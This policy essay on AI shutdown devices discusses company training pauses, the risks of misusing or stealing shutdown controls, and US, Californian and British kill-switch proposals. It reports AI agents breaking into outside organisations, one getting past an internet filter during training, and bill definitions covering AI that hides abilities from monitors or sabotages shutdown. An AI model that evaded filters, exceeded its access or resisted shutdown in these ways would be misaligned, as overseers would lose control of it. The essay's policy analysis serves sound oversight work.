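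Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends on the threat as well as these figures, and $5.4 billion is very little compared with human survival. But people would see the cost of a shutdown, and they would not see the disaster it prevented, so whoever ordered it might never be able to prove that it was necessary.

### Stoppages in 2026

Nobody has ever shut down the world's AI data centres, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller shutdowns. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models for all users, whatever they were using them for. Because Anthropic controlled the models, it could stop offering them without cutting the power to a building. The case shows that a legal order can stop a leading model when the company is able and willing to obey.

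The other stoppages mostly affected training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

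Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Reports differ about the cause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), links it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident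 that additional safeguards were in place.

Published accounts of these pauses describe decisions by the companies and mention no hand-operated device. The pauses mainly concerned models in training or testing, so they presumably hurt mostly the companies, by delaying their products. They are good evidence that developers can tolerate weeks without some of their training. The data centres kept their power, however, so the pauses provide little evidence about how a bank or a hospital would cope without its servers.

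### Sabotage, theft and blackmail

Devices that can stop the world's AI are dangerous because people could use them for reasons unrelated to a rogue AI. An angry employee might use one to hurt the company, or an investor might bet against the company's shares and then pay someone to cut the power. In 2007, a technician acting alone shut down the California grid's data centre.

Shared keys help prevent misuse even when custodians can conspire. As an invented example, suppose that each of the 2,500 custodians has a one in 10,000 chance of wanting to misuse a device in a given year. If any one custodian could operate it, someone would misuse one about once every four years. If the device needs two of a site's five custodians, a dishonest custodian must recruit one of the other four. With a 5% chance of persuading each, the attempt succeeds about 19% of the time, and a malicious shutdown happens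 about once in 22 years. The rate would be lower if colleagues who refused reported the offer.

An outsider could break in and pull the handle. Guards and locks reduce this danger, and the device adds less to it than it might seem to, because a saboteur who reaches the switchgear can already open breakers by hand. However, the device would make a shutdown faster and more complete, since it disconnects the grid and backup supplies together. A site should therefore protect the handle at least as well as it protects the switchgear.

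A thief would probably find the codes more useful than a device. Whoever stole the coordinators' list of ten-digit codes could send a convincing order to all 500 sites. To prevent this, two offices could each keep half of every code on paper, so that both would have to take part in sending an order. Someone who stole one office's half would still have to guess five digits for each site. With one guess per site, the chance of fooling at least one site would be about 0.5%. But neither office could then order a shutdown if the other were out of reach.

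Losing a portable pulse emitter would be much worse than losing a handle fixed to a wall. A thief could use the emitter against a hospital or an airport, and the damage might be permanent.

A blackmailer who threatens to trigger the device could demand more if people can't undo the shutdown. An average site in the test case holds chips worth about $1.2 billion, all of which would be lost if the device destroys them. A device that only cuts the power would waste $660,000 of hardware value a day until the owner resets the breakers, and the interruption could also harm users. This is a strong reason to prefer a reversible cut-off, even if a destructive one would work slightly better against the AI.

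Governments could also misuse the devices. An official might order a shutdown on a pretext to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to let a favoured competitor catch up. Guards would not prevent this, because the official would have the authority to give the order. The law could instead require written reasons, evidence that independent experts can examine, prompt review by a court, and a public report afterwards. Custodians could also refuse any order that did not name a specific incident and the sites it concerned.

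### False reassurance

The devices could do harm without anyone ever using them, if developers took more risks because they believed the devices would save them. Let *r* be the number of dangerous escapes per year and *s* the chance that the devices stop each one. The number of unstopped escapes per year is then:

*H* = *r* × (1 − *s*)

If the devices stop half of all escapes and nothing else changes, the danger halves. But if developers respond by taking risks that double the number of escapes, the benefit disappears. In general, devices that stop a fraction *s* of escapes break even when escapes rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The less reliable the devices are, the smaller the increase that cancels their benefit. Devices that stop only 10% of escapes, for example, do more harm than good once escapes rise by more than about 11%.

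Overconfidence in the devices would be worse. Developers who thought the devices worked 90% of the time might tolerate ten times as many escapes, expecting the danger to stay the same. If the devices actually worked only 50% of the time, the danger would be five times as high as without them.

The objection that a safeguard may encourage carelessness applies to every safeguard, and people still install fire doors even though they might make someone less careful about fire. The objection is stronger for shutdown devices because nobody can observe how well they work against a real rogue AI. Realistic drills would help if governments published the failures as well as the successes. Regulators could also judge each model as though the devices did not exist, and refuse permission for any model that would be too dangerous without them. Developers would then gain no commercial advantage from citing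 the devices.

### Why states might refuse foreign-controlled devices

A worldwide scheme needs many governments to accept the devices, and each would ask who could order their use. A foreign power that controlled the devices in a country's data centres could stop its companies, public services and perhaps military work without using force. Foreign custodians would also see how many chips a site held and when it was busy, information useful to an intelligence agency. Relying on a friendly government would also carry risk, because its policy might change after an election.

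The burden would be uneven as well. Most of the large sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, so American companies would have to accept the most shutdown devices. Countries with few data centres would have less hardware to lose, but they might depend heavily on services that run on American machines and would have little say over a shutdown there.

The obvious compromise is for each government to appoint its own custodians and let foreign inspectors check that the device works, without giving them keys. Governments would accept this scheme more easily because a shutdown would require their consent, but it would be less dependable in a crisis because a host could refuse to act. If ten governments each had an independent 10% chance of refusing in an emergency, all ten would cooperate only about 35% of the time.

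A 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes a deterrent that does not require consent. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is modelled loosely on the nuclear standoff. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would know this, none would have much reason to make the attempt.

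Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by agreeing which projects would provoke sabotage and how attacks might escalate, by building data centres away from cities, and by using inspections to reassure rivals.

Sabotage is meant to deter governments and companies from building a dangerous system, whereas a handle would stop a system that already exists and has escaped its owner. A custodian would ideally have the owner's help, but a saboteur acts against the owner. This lets sabotage work in countries that would never accept a foreign device, but makes it far more dangerous. A rival might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, and a country whose data centres were attacked might retaliate against other kinds of targets. A secret project might also finish before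 anyone knew to attack it.

Shutdown devices could make such a confrontation less violent. Instead of launching a missile, a worried government could ask the host to switch off a particular hall and send inspectors to confirm that the power was off. But a saboteur could also use the devices, by bribing two custodians rather than planning an attack. A state that expected sabotage would therefore have a reason not to install the devices unless it trusted its custodians.

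### The laws under discussion

The legal proposals of 2026 deal mainly with who may order a company to stop a model. The table compares the American proposals as of the beginning of December.

| Measure | Who decides on a shutdown | Trigger | Physical or offline switch required? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | No; the company needs a "technical capability" | Introduced in July, not enacted |
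| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | An AI system becomes uncontrollable | Its sponsor asks for a kill switch without specifying the kind | A senator blocked fast passage in September |
| Governor Newsom's executive order, California | Nobody, as the order only starts a review | None | No | Signed in September; review complete |
| Recommendations from that review | State officials | An emergency | No particular device named | Legislators would have to act on them |

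### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover any company that operated such a system, offered it to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses and national security risks.

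Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. Because a shutdown can do damage, the bill tells the Secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

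The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a covered incident had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down the AI;
- the AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
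- the AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second of these requires harm, so the government could act early. The last is so broad that it might cover many ordinary malfunctions, although the response would have to be proportionate to the incident. By comparison, a worldwide shutdown lasting a working day would itself cause more than $100 million in economic damage.

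An exception for testing makes it unclear which incidents the Act covers. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills. A lawyer could argue that the exception applies to the break-in, or that it doesn't because the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. Since the break-in helped to prompt the bill, Congress should state in the text whether the exception covers such cases.

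In a hypothetical case from Colgan and colleagues that shows another gap, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model in a shared data centre. The firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the model, so the Secretary could not order it to stop. The model's developer might be large enough, but it would have no control over the machines. A company that only rented out the building would not clearly fall under the Act either, although its staff would be best placed to cut the power.

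A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would then verify its compliance. A power cut would preserve the weights but could lose records that the servers had not yet saved. The Act sets no time limit on an order and does not explain how the Secretary should decide that a restart is safe.

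The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Requiring the company to obey first suits an emergency, because a rogue AI could do a lot of harm during a legal dispute. But a company that received a mistaken order might lose a week of business before anyone reversed it.

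The fine for disobeying a shutdown order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so for the largest developers the fine might be cheaper than stopping. The government could also ask a court to intervene, but that would take time.

The bill is most lenient about broken equipment. A technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for paperwork, but it could also mean that a company faced no penalty for an emergency shutdown system that failed when it was needed, as long as the company repaired it in time. Frequent tests would uncover such defects earlier. The bill doesn't require them, though the Secretary might by regulation.

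The Act does not require a handle, a breaker or any other offline device, so a company could comply with software that a rogue AI might be able to reach. An offline cut-off could shut a system down completely, but it could not suspend a single account, so a company would need software as well.

Supporters see the bill as a minimum precaution. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it a commonsense safeguard. Lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Lieu argued in August that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).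 If Congress does not pass the bill before its present session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants to leave the decision to the companies. He told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States should have to equip it with a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems and people might lose control of the process.

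On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, warning that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis" and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

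The objection did not defeat the bill, but Kennedy would have to use the Senate's ordinary, slower procedure to pass it. The day before the objection, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that neither Kennedy's bill nor two competing AI bills had a timetable for a vote. In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026), the conservative commentator Dmitri Bolt argues that Paul was right.

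Paul's concern about breadth is fair, and the House bill partly addresses it with cost and revenue thresholds. A small company selling prescription software would not have to build a switch, but it would still lose the service if its software relied on a large model that the government ordered someone else to shut down. Clinics therefore need a fallback more than a switch of their own.

Companies know their systems best, and leaving the decision to them would prevent politicians from using the switch against a company that had fallen out of favour. But a company loses money by stopping, and may be slow to recognise that its own model is the problem. OpenAI, for example, did not at first realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Government officials would have known even less at that point, so the House bill would not have made the shutdown faster unless someone had warned them.

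### California's order and recommendations

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not require anyone to install a switch.

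Newsom admitted that an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. The experts who were to help define the term were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Goldman counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in governing AI safety.

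The order asked the experts to consider having an independent organisation continually verify that a switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This improves on the House bill, because a company might otherwise discover a defect only in an emergency. Independent verification would suit hand-operated devices particularly well, since an inspector can pull a handle and check whether the power goes off.

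Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

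The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days, the limit in the House bill, to 48 hours. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' attack on 20 July. A 15-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 4 August, and a 48-hour limit until 22 July. Even 48 hours is too long if officials are to order a shutdown during an attack, so an emergency law would need a separate duty to alert them immediately.

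Verification depends on auditors whom the companies cannot influence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself and licensing them, so that it could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The same arrangement would be useful for inspecting cut-off devices, because their owners would prefer not to be told that the devices had failed.

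California can regulate companies based in the state more easily than the buildings where their models run, which may be in other states. A custodian in Texas, for example, would have no obvious duty to obey a California official, so the state would have to order the developer to stop the model, and the developer would have to pass the order on.

California's legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December. Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bill they pass. The recommendations have no legal force until they become law.

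### The British amendment and the custodians' authority

The British government rejected the proposed kill-switch amendment, so it created neither a shutdown power nor a duty to install any kind of switch. The government argued that the country cannot simply turn AI off, which is correct for models that run abroad. If ministers shut down every data centre in Britain, people there, including a rogue AI's accomplices, could still use a model running in Texas. But the argument does not rule out a power to shut down buildings in Britain, because a rogue AI might be running in one of them.

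None of the American proposals gives a custodian the right to cut the power without an order. A custodian who did so might be sued for the losses or charged with a crime, and might be unable to prove later that the danger had been real. One who refused an order might face no penalty, because the proposals apply to companies rather than individuals. A law for hand-operated devices would have to protect custodians who act in good faith, punish deliberate misuse, and specify which custodians may act on their own when they cannot reach anyone in authority. It would also have to name the official who can permit a restart, since the owner would want one as soon as possible.
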